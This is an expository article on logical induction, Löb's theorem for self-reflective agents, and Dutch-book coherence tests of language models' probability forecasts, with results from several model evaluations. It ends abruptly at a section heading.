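A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the theorem prover outputs "φ or ψ", the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

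Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one firm, with less weight on traders further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the trades are continuous. The firm's total gain therefore stays below a dollar. Since the firm would make unlimited profits if any one trader could, no efficient trader exploits the market.

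The usual way to prove that an inductor has some property is to describe a trader who would get rich if it didn't. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. If the limit for some theorem were 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 10 cents a day. If φ and ψ exclude each other, their limiting prices must add up to the price of "φ or ψ", or a trader could profit without risk. Haim Gaifman proved that prices meeting these conditions form a single probability distribution over the worlds that fit the axioms, so the inductor is coherent in the limit.

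The inductor's prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Each claim of the form "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but this may take far longer than n days. The inductor's price for the nth claim on day n still approaches $1, because a trader who bought at lower prices would eventually collect on every ticket. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. So a reasoner can assign 10% to a digit of π it has not computed and still be coherent in the limit.

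Arithmetic can describe computer programs, so it can also describe the inductor's own prices. Take any sequence of claims φₙ that is easy to generate, and ask the inductor on day n whether its price for φₙ that day is between a and b. For any margins δₙ that are easy to compute and shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that

if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ.

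If the price is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the inductor gives a probability below εₙ to the claim that the price is inside it. These are approximate forms of axioms 4 and 5. The inductor becomes almost certain which side of a threshold its credence is on, except when the credence is very close to the threshold.

### What the criterion does not promise

All of these guarantees apply only in the long run. A market with absurd prices for its first million days can still be a logical inductor, because traders can win only a finite amount in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues write that "it's hard to say" whether the inductor gets its own probability right for a particular claim on a particular day, since it may not have learned the pattern yet.

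No program can compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to come within a given distance of 1. Suppose one could name, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for an ε and a day later than the one named for it on which the price was 1 − ε or less. One of the searches would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no method can decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable.

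Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Their algorithm is extremely slow, and a user cannot direct it to work on a particular question. The logical induction criterion also cannot be used to test a language model, because any finite set of answers could come from a reasoner that meets the criterion or from one that violates it.

Even the limiting prices fail a condition proposed by Gaifman, that a reasoner's credence in "every number has property F" should approach certainty as it checks more numbers and finds that they all have F. No computable procedure can satisfy this condition and also be coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that, in a language containing arithmetic, a probability function that meets Gaifman's condition cannot even be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. Such a function would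 give probability 1 to the true sentences of arithmetic and 0 to the false ones, so "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic contains no such definition.

### Traders who can combine only a few claims

Dragonevskiy instead limits the number of claims a trader can combine. This gives a graded standard that a finite set of answers can meet or fail to meet. A trader at level k can hold tickets on at most k claims, and a rule of inference must connect them. At level 2, it can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two wordings of the same claim. Level 3 adds bets on two premises and their conclusion.

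Any two of the three Danube answers are coherent on their own, so a trader at level 2 cannot make a sure profit from them. A trader at level 3 makes 0.35 on three tickets, or about 0.117 per ticket. For any list of probabilities, this profit per ticket equals the distance from coherence. Here, changing each answer by 0.117, to about 0.853, 0.863 and 0.717, makes them coherent, and no set of smaller changes would.

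The guaranteed profit per ticket never decreases as k increases. When k equals the total number of claims, zero profit means full coherence. For a fixed k, the check is fast because each group is small and the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of claims.

Answers can pass many levels and still be incoherent. In the race with seven horses, a buyer of 50-cent tickets on all seven trios was sure to lose, but any six of those prices are coherent. If each of the four horses outside the omitted trio has a probability of 1/4, each of the other six trios has a probability of 1/2, because it contains exactly two of those four horses.

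Passing a low level still has some value. Suppose that no conclusion falls more than δ below the lowest probability that its premises allow. Consider a chain of n inferences, each using the previous conclusion and at most m other premises, all with probabilities of at least 1 − ε. Then the probability that the final conclusion is false is at most

(the probability that the starting claim is false) + n(mε + δ).

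If the starting claim and ten further premises each have a probability of 0.99, and δ is 0.01, the conclusion after ten steps has a probability of at least 0.79. Correcting the answers at any level also reduces their squared error, however the claims turn out, if the correction is the smallest one measured by squared difference. For the Danube answers, this is the same correction as before, and it reduces the total squared error from 0.161 to 0.120 if all three claims are true.

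These levels come from a single-author preprint by Dragonevskiy, who acknowledges that most of the mathematics is older. The levels correspond to the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, which optimization theorists have used since 1990, and the link between Dutch books and distance was also known. Dragonevskiy's contribution is to match the levels with limited traders and to use such traders in training language models. Dragonevskiy calls a model's level its degree of understanding, but the results don't depend on that name.

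### Löb's theorem

Even with more computing power, an agent that can reason about its own beliefs would face another obstacle to ideal reasoning, which concerns axiom T.

A KD45 agent believes Bφ → φ for every φ, even when some of its beliefs are false. This does no harm as long as the agent's language has no sentences that refer to themselves. Answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a theory containing arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of φ, then φ", it also proves φ. The same reasoning applies to belief, so a KD45 agent whose language allows self-reference would believe every φ, including contradictions.

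*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the version of Löb's theorem for belief. This version requires K, axiom 4, necessitation and a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if the agent believes ψ, then φ". Arithmetic contains such sentences because numbers can encode sentences. Let φ be "the Danube flows through Paris", and suppose the agent believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true. The agent can then reason about itself as follows.

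1. If the agent believes ψ, then by K it believes "if the agent believes ψ, then φ".
2. By axiom 4 it also believes that it believes ψ. By K again, it believes φ.
3. So if the agent believes ψ, it believes φ. And if it believes φ, then φ is true. So if the agent believes ψ, φ is true.
4. The last sentence is equivalent to ψ, so the agent has now proved ψ to itself and believes it.
5. By axiom 4, the agent believes that it believes ψ. Together with step 3, this leads it to believe φ.

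The agent now believes that the Danube flows through Paris. The same argument works for any sentence φ, so an agent that believes Bφ → φ for every φ believes every sentence.

Giving up the general belief and keeping only D does not help. By necessitation, an agent with D believes that it does not believe any contradiction. Since a contradiction is never true, this amounts to believing "if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true". By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes the contradiction. Ahrenbach concludes that KD45 and the standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, fail for agents that can form self-referential sentences.

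The theorem shows that if an agent with K, 4 and enough arithmetic believes that all its beliefs are true, then it believes everything. It leaves open whether an agent's beliefs are in fact all true.

### Self-reference with probabilities

The derivation uses K several times, and K fails for threshold belief because the premises' chances of being false add up. At a threshold of 0.9, an agent that only just believes both premises in step 2 could have a credence of little more than 0.8 in φ. As *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* explains, uses of K typically produce a weaker kind of belief than the proof started with, so the conclusion of one step may be too weak for the next step to use.

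No other derivation can get around this, because Löb's theorem is false for a coherent agent with threshold beliefs that knows it gives contradictions a probability of 0. Such an agent is certain that it does not believe any contradiction. By the reasoning about D, it is also certain that if it believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true. Löb's theorem would then require it to believe a contradiction, but it does not. *Comparing Payor and Löb* makes the same point informally with the example of someone who is confident that their credence in a claim is accurate and still thinks the claim very unlikely.

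But threshold belief only partly avoids Löb's theorem, because K does hold for certainty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) notes that "has probability 1" behaves as an operator with both K and necessitation. If the agent were also certain that axiom 4 held for its certainties, Löb's theorem would apply.

Exact introspection also conflicts with coherence more directly. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* discusses a sentence, here called λ, which reads "the probability of λ is less than 1/2". Suppose a coherent agent is always certain of its exact credences. If its credence in λ is below 1/2, it is certain that λ is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 1/2 or more, it is certain that λ is false, so its credence should be 0. Van Eijck and Renne's proof of axioms 4 and 5 assumes the agent has this exact knowledge, so their framework cannot include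 λ.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out in 2013 by weakening introspection very slightly. Their reflection principle, which *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* discusses, applies to all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

The P inside the brackets is the agent's own term for its credences. The agent is certain that its credence lies in any open interval that contains it, however narrow, but it need not be certain of the exact value. Its credence in λ must be exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that this credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, but it cannot tell whether the credence is below 1/2, so it remains undecided about λ. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its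 own truth, since a language can still describe its own probabilities to any desired precision.

Axioms 4 and 5 mostly still hold. At a threshold of 0.9, an agent whose credence in φ is above 0.9 is certain that it is above 0.9, so axiom 4 holds. Axiom 5 can fail only when the credence is exactly 0.9. The loss matters more for certainty, because an agent with a credence of 1 in φ is certain that this credence is above 0.999, or above any other number below 1, but the principle does not make it certain that the credence is exactly 1. The derivation of Löb's theorem needs axiom 4 for certainty, so it fails here.

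*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proves that a P satisfying the reflection principle exists, but acknowledges that the proof does not show how to compute it. Logical induction later provided a computable approximation. For the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", the inductor's price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

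A logical inductor also learns to trust its future credences, which is a probabilistic substitute for believing that T holds of itself. Roughly, its present credence in φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Let φ be "the later credence in φ will be below 0.5". Conditional on that later credence being exactly 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability close to 0, because φ would then be false.

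## Betting tests of probability forecasts

A trader who can combine only a few claims will miss some contradictions, but a computer can search every combination of bets when the claims concern few possible outcomes. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed this search as a test for language models. If the search finds no Dutch book, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that the same answers will pass every other coherence test. Andrews and Sarkar ran the test on forecasts of stock returns.

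### The linear program

For each stock and date, Andrews and Sarkar gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about z, the next day's return divided by the same standard deviation. They split z into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The bins combine into 14 events, such as "z is below 0", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a new session with no access to the other questions or answers.

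A bettor can buy or sell tickets on any of the 14 events at the model's stated probabilities. The formula given earlier for an opponent's profit then gives the bettor's profit in each of the four bins. The arbitrage profit is the largest amount the bettor can guarantee when the stakes (the numbers of tickets bought or sold) add up to at most 1. Without this cap, the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling every bet. A computer finds the arbitrage profit by maximising a number t, subject to the profit being at least t in every bin. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

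In one of the less coherent cases, the model gave 0.4000 to the bin from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the bin from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the first two probabilities add up to 0.7833. The bettor therefore buys a third of a ticket on each bin and sells a third of a ticket on their union, which brings in (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.01113 at the start. If z lands in either bin, the bettor collects on one ticket and pays out the same amount on another. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor makes 0.01113 wherever z lands, without betting on any of the other 11 events.

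As with the Danube answers, this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single answer. The three answers must change by a total of 0.0334 to become coherent, so one of them must change by at least a third of that, or 0.01113.

The same result holds in general. If some coherent forecast is within d of every stated probability, then a bettor would gain at most d on average per unit staked if that forecast were right, so no set of bets can guarantee more than d. A game shows that the bettor can guarantee as much as the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. An opponent picks a coherent forecast, and the bettor then responds. The bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event where the two forecasts differ most, which earns that difference on average. The opponent therefore picks the forecast that makes this largest difference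 as small as possible, and the difference that remains is the distance. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can do equally well by moving first, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

### Results for fifteen models

The sample consisted of 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. Fifteen models gave 365,100 answers, of which 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Andrews and Sarkar used it for their detailed experiments because it had looked especially coherent in early trials and came out just before the first date in the sample.

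Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.002067, so on average, moving each of the 14 answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made them coherent. The profit is small, but rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of it. The profit reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Because the test does not need outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to forecasts of single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, where the mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

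The other 14 models were all less coherent, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.1994. Against a forecaster who answered 0.5 to all 14 questions, the bettor would make 0.25 by selling a quarter of a ticket on each bin, taking in 0.50 and paying out 0.25. The ranking may partly reflect the providers' default reasoning settings, which Andrews and Sarkar left unchanged. They caution that they have not shown that the order would stay the same if the models were asked in other ways.

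Accuracy varied much less, partly because next-day returns are very hard to predict. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If z followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a score of about 0.205 on these questions.

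Even so, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Several of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, though, and a model that had memorised them would be both accurate and coherent.

### Coherence and accuracy

Coherence and accuracy are linked partly by mathematical necessity. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends the earlier point about squared error to any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credences. Each such rule has a matching measure of distance. Replacing an incoherent set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, by that measure, improves the total score by at least the distance between them, however the events turn out.

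For the Brier score, the matching distance is the sum of the squared changes. Making Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts coherent would therefore have lowered its average score by at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003. The actual gain would probably have been larger, since making forecasts coherent usually requires changing several answers. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.019.

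The nearest coherent forecast depends on how distance is measured. If two experts give the same event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, one measure that Hess and Levine study gives the plain average, 0.70, and another gives 0.75, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Hess and Levine prove that measures of this kind give a single nearest forecast if some coherent forecast is at a finite distance. The linear program can leave several forecasts equally near because it measures distance only by the largest change. It is therefore better for measuring how incoherent a set of answers is than for choosing a replacement.

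Earlier tests checked particular relations between forecasts instead of searching for the best bet against a whole set. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) sought to find errors in systems whose answers people cannot check. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events and counted violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions paired with their negations, the violation rate was 53% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11% for GPT-4. The gap was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, with rates of 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 59% for GPT-4.

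Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten relations, with questions taken from prediction markets or generated from news articles. They also measured inconsistency by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but their bookmaker lets the bettor move the price of a claim. A bettor who moves it from f to p gains log p − log f if the claim is true, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it is false.

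The logarithmic measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation sum to 0.10 more than one, and probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.10 less than one. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs, while the logarithmic measure gives about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The extra weight seems right if a forecast of 1% is supposed to mean something very different from one of 11%.

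Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the profit reached 0.01. The table shows five of their checks, with failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The last column gives the correlation, across all the forecasters they analysed, between inconsistency on a check and the Brier score. In each pair, the first figure is for market questions and the second is for news questions.

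| Relation | Condition | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
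| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best on the market questions and was among the best predictors on the news questions. The negation check was a poor predictor, since its correlation with accuracy changed sign between the two sets. Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. A high correlation therefore does not mean that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate.

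They tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program generated a related question, asked the model both questions, and replaced the original answer with the one from the nearest consistent set of answers. Consistency improved on the relations the program used, but neither consistency on other relations nor accuracy improved reliably. The theorem allows this, because it guarantees a better total score for the whole set but not a better score for each answer. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.3 to its negation. Correcting these to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08, but makes the answer about the claim worse.

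Checks that cover only some logical relations can also miss incoherence. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. On the 14 stock questions, a bettor could make a large arbitrage profit of 0.25 against the same forecaster.

The conjunction check, however, detects every incoherent set of probabilities for the three claims it covers. Hess and Levine show that the coherent forecasts for any list of events form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that each face corresponds to one inequality that a bookmaker must check. For "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the solid is a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to the three inequalities in the conjunction check and the requirement that the probability of "warm and rainy" not be negative. With more events, the number of faces can grow quickly, and small groups of answers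 can each be coherent when the whole set is not, as the race with seven horses showed. The linear program tests all the inequalities together without listing them.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions combined several outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks at once, with 14 questions on each and 16 on combinations such as "stock A lands in the lowest bin and stock B in the highest". Including the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.00244, more than the baseline figure itself.

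Adding questions cannot lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. A fairer comparison used eight questions in every set, four about single bins and four about combinations. In the linked sets, the four combinations made up one of the bins, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's probability. In the dispersed sets, each combination belonged to a different bin. Profit was higher on the linked sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison using two days. A linked set contains one more equation that the answers can violate, so the model may have reasoned equally well about both kinds of set.

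The wording of the prompt affected coherence even when the 14 events stayed the same. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each bin made it more coherent. Naming the company made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline reduced coherence more. But incoherence also rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count the past returns in each bin, start from those proportions and then use its judgement. This may be because the model applied its judgement separately to each question.

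Some remarks with no bearing on the forecast raised incoherence by about a factor of ten. The two with the largest effects were "my gut says the probability is around 70%", from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting, and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." Remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70% produced smaller but still significant increases.

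A figure of 70% could make a model's probabilities incoherent by pulling every answer toward 0.7. If the probabilities of an event and its complement both move toward 0.7, their sum rises above one. Evidence that makes an event more likely must make its complement less likely by the same amount, so a user's optimism can't justify such a sum, even if it is weak evidence about the stock.

Random variation between answers explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging five answers reduced the profit only modestly. Fluri and colleagues found something similar with older models. When they asked the same question four times, the variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

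Andrews and Sarkar ran all of these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B and only on stock returns. The results might differ for a model that starts out much less coherent, or for questions about elections or illnesses, where the prompt contains no list of past data to count.

### Asking about all the events at once

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, while pairing less closely related events increased it.

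The result shows that GPT-OSS-120B can apply the relations between the events when it sees them together. It is weak evidence that the model had a coherent belief all along, which the separate questions measured badly, because the model could have made up a distribution on seeing the list. Once it has chosen four probabilities for the bins that sum to one, the other ten answers follow by addition. A model that can do this will pass, even if it would choose four quite different numbers in the next session.

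The separate answers are better evidence, though mixed. They were on average only 0.2 percentage points from coherence, which is far too close for unrelated guesses. However, every session's prompt included the same 60 returns, so the answers could have agreed because the model worked out similar frequencies from the same data each time. Stray remarks, such as one about the user's phone battery, also affected the answers despite having nothing to do with the stock, which counts against a stable belief. A more direct test would ask the model about the full list several times, with and without such remarks, and compare the distributions. They should be similar if the model already had a belief.

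Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books on questions where the prompt supplied no data. In 30 scenarios, they paired forecasting questions about politics, business and similar subjects with negations, rewordings or stricter versions, ten of each type. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.60 that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 0.80 that it would control at least 75%. A bettor could buy a ticket paying 1 on the first outcome for 0.60 and sell one on the second for 0.80, for a sure profit of at least 0.20.

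For almost every combination of model and scenario type, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation when the questions were asked in separate chats. When they were asked one after another in a single chat, the share of scenarios with a violation fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google. The third model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, also improved markedly. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no "persistent common representation" that carries over between conversations.

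The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The second half goes further than the data, because a stable belief with a noisy readout would also produce violations. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, so even two answers to the same question could have differed. That difference would have counted as a violation if the second question had been a rewording. However, the good results within a single chat do not show that the model had a prior belief. If its context includes the 0.35 it gave to a claim, it can give 0.65 to the negation by subtraction, whether or not 0.35 reflected a stable belief.

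An earlier experiment by Fluri and colleagues also suggests that models can be consistent when prompted to check a particular relation without being consistent in general. They told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and then answer both. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases, and it did not change significantly for Bayes' rule. If the instruction had helped the model consult a coherent set of beliefs, the other relations should have improved too.

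Hess and Levine propose looking for such beliefs inside the model instead of in its answers. They would train several probes, which are simple functions that turn a model's internal activity into a probability, using different layers of the network and different wordings of related claims. If the probes' outputs were close to some coherent distribution, one might say that the model "has beliefs" about those claims. If they were far from one, either the model has no such beliefs or the probes failed to find them. Because training rewards the probes for being coherent, a good result would be convincing only if the outputs stayed coherent on claims not used in training.

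## Whether a model accepts the consequences of its own answers

A model that gives a probability of 0.95 to a claim p, and 0.95 to "p implies q", has already limited what it can coherently give to q. The general rule is known as Adams's bound, after the philosopher Ernest Adams, although Dragonevskiy traces the idea back to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Call one minus a claim's probability the doubt about it. The doubt about a conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises:

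1 − P(q) ≤ (1 − P(p)) + (1 − P(p → q)).

As with the claims about the Danube, q can be false only if at least one premise is false. Each premise has a 0.05 probability of being false, so the probability of q must be at least 0.90. Logicians count "p implies q" as true whenever q is true, so q cannot be more probable than the implication, which has a probability of 0.95. A coherent probability for q is therefore anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95.

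Suppose the model gives q only 0.60. An opponent sells the model a one-dollar ticket on each premise for 95 cents and buys one on q for 60 cents, which puts the opponent $1.30 ahead. The tickets then pay as follows.

| p | q | Opponent pays on the premises | Opponent collects on q | Opponent's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $2 | $1 | $0.30 |
| True | False | $1 | $0 | $0.30 |
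| False | True | $1 | $1 | $1.30 |
| False | False | $1 | $0 | $0.30 |

The guaranteed profit of 30 cents on three tickets equals 0.90 minus q. It corresponds to an arbitrage profit, in Andrews and Sarkar's sense, of 0.10 per ticket.

Adams's bound is a fairer test of stated probabilities than axiom K, because a coherent bettor can violate K at any threshold. K can also miss incoherent answers. If a model gives 0.89 to both p and "if p then q", it must give q at least 0.78 to be coherent, but K with a threshold of 0.9 sets no minimum for q.

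The bound also weakens as premises accumulate, as it should. Twenty premises, each with probability 0.95, put no lower limit above zero on the probability of their conclusion. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise treats it as invalid to infer that two claims are probably both true from the fact that each is probably true.

### Ten linked questions

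The simplest consequences involve a claim and its negation, or a short list of claims of which exactly one is true. Li and colleagues used both in their tests, which covered 160 items. Of these, 100 are pairs of sentences, where the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The other 60 are medical research questions, where the evidence supplied may support "yes", "no" or neither. Each item has three possible labels, and the researchers stated in every question that exactly one applies.

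Li and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions about each of the three possible labels. For "entailment", they asked whether the label is entailment, whether it is not entailment, and whether it is either neutral or contradiction. Their tenth question was which label applies.

Li and colleagues put the questions to Qwen3.8-27B and to Jev, a model that TypeSafe released in September 2026 and describes as trained for calibrated decisions. Jev answers with a probability instead of text. Its answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated, so the researchers asked every question twice. They estimated that this variation alone would give a perfectly coherent system an average error of 0.013 on its probabilities for a claim and its negation, and they call this figure the noise floor.

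| Check | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the sum for a claim and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with an error above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev came closest to coherence on negation, but its error was still about five times the noise floor. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities had fewer errors above 0.1 than Jev's, but those errors tended to be much larger.

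A system can score well on a test like this just by being confident, because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for error. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 253 pairs in which Jev and the first-token readout gave the original claim nearly the same probability. Jev's error on these was 0.028 and the readout's was 0.257, so confidence does not explain the gap. The gap grew when Li and colleagues left out labels such as "contradiction", whose negation is a double negative, so double negatives don't explain it either.

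Jev's errors were larger when it was uncertain, while the first-token readout was about as incoherent when it was confident as when it was not. Jev's average error was 0.142 when its probability for the original claim was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 from one half. The readout gave too little probability to the complement of a label whether the question used "not" or listed the other two labels, so the word "not" is not the main cause of this error.

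Wording may still account for part of the errors. "Not entailment" and "either neutral or contradiction" describe the same event, but Jev's probabilities for two such descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negation. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, so they cannot tell how much of the error comes from logic and how much from phrasing. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B only with its reasoning mode off.

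Asking all ten questions in one request left Jev's error at 0.064, but GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully coherent when given all its stock questions together. Jev may have no step for deriving some answers from others, although TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture.

### Three labels that sum to more than one

Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so a coherent system's probabilities for them must sum to 1. Jev's summed to 1.14 on average (0.380 per label), and the sum exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. An opponent who sold Jev a ticket on each label, priced at Jev's stated probability and paying one dollar if the label is correct, would make 14 cents per item on average.

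A model with a systematic error of this kind cannot be well calibrated, and the error can be found without knowing the correct labels. Claims of the form "the label is X" are true one time in three across the whole test, but Jev assigns them a probability of 38%. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) gives the exact relationship between incoherence and calibration error for such sets of claims, and more generally uses incoherence to put a lower limit on that error.

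The excess can be much larger when a model judges an answer it has just given. Matta and colleagues had Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times, and after each answer asked for the probability that it was correct. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the different answers, counting answers with the same meaning once. The total should be at most one, but it was off by about 5 on average, equivalent to giving each of six mutually exclusive answers a probability near one.

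*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates part of the cause. It reports models' confidence in all four options of multiple-choice questions, with each option presented either as the model's own answer or as the user's. The four confidences summed to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Both sets of totals are incoherent, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive options can't sum to more than 100%, whoever proposed them. The higher totals for the model's own answers suggest that the usual procedure, in which a model answers a question and then rates its answer, makes the incoherence worse.

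People make a milder version of the same mistake. Psychologists have found that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about one, while their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities sum to more than one. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of future events and combined the answers into sums that should be zero, such as

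P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

People's errors had tended to cancel when a sum had as many plus signs as minus signs, as this one does. Sums with more plus signs had tended to come out above zero. The models' answers followed the same pattern, though larger models had smaller errors.

One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths consider is that the underlying beliefs are coherent, but each answer is pulled towards one half. On this account, people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases, counting those in which the event happens, and mixing the result with a prior expectation of 50%. If the underlying probability is θ and the strength of the pull is s, the average answer is

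(1 − 2s) · θ + s.

Suppose a model's answers are pulled toward one half, so that it states (1 − 2s)p + s when its underlying probability is p. If the underlying probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one, the answers sum to (1 − 2s) + 2s = 1, which doesn't reveal the pull. For three claims, exactly one of which is true, the answers sum to (1 − 2s) + 3s = 1 + s.

Jev's sum of 1.14 would correspond to a pull of 0.14. The formula then predicts an average of 0.62 for questions of the form "either neutral or contradiction", which is about what Jev averaged. But it also predicts 0.62 for questions with "not", where Jev averaged 0.67. A constant pull of 0.14 would also keep every answer between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev's answers often fell outside that range.

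Zhu and Griffiths argue that these human-like patterns are inherent in models that generate text one token at a time. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for the three labels are evidence against this, since they summed to 0.71, an error in the opposite direction.

### GPT-5 and people

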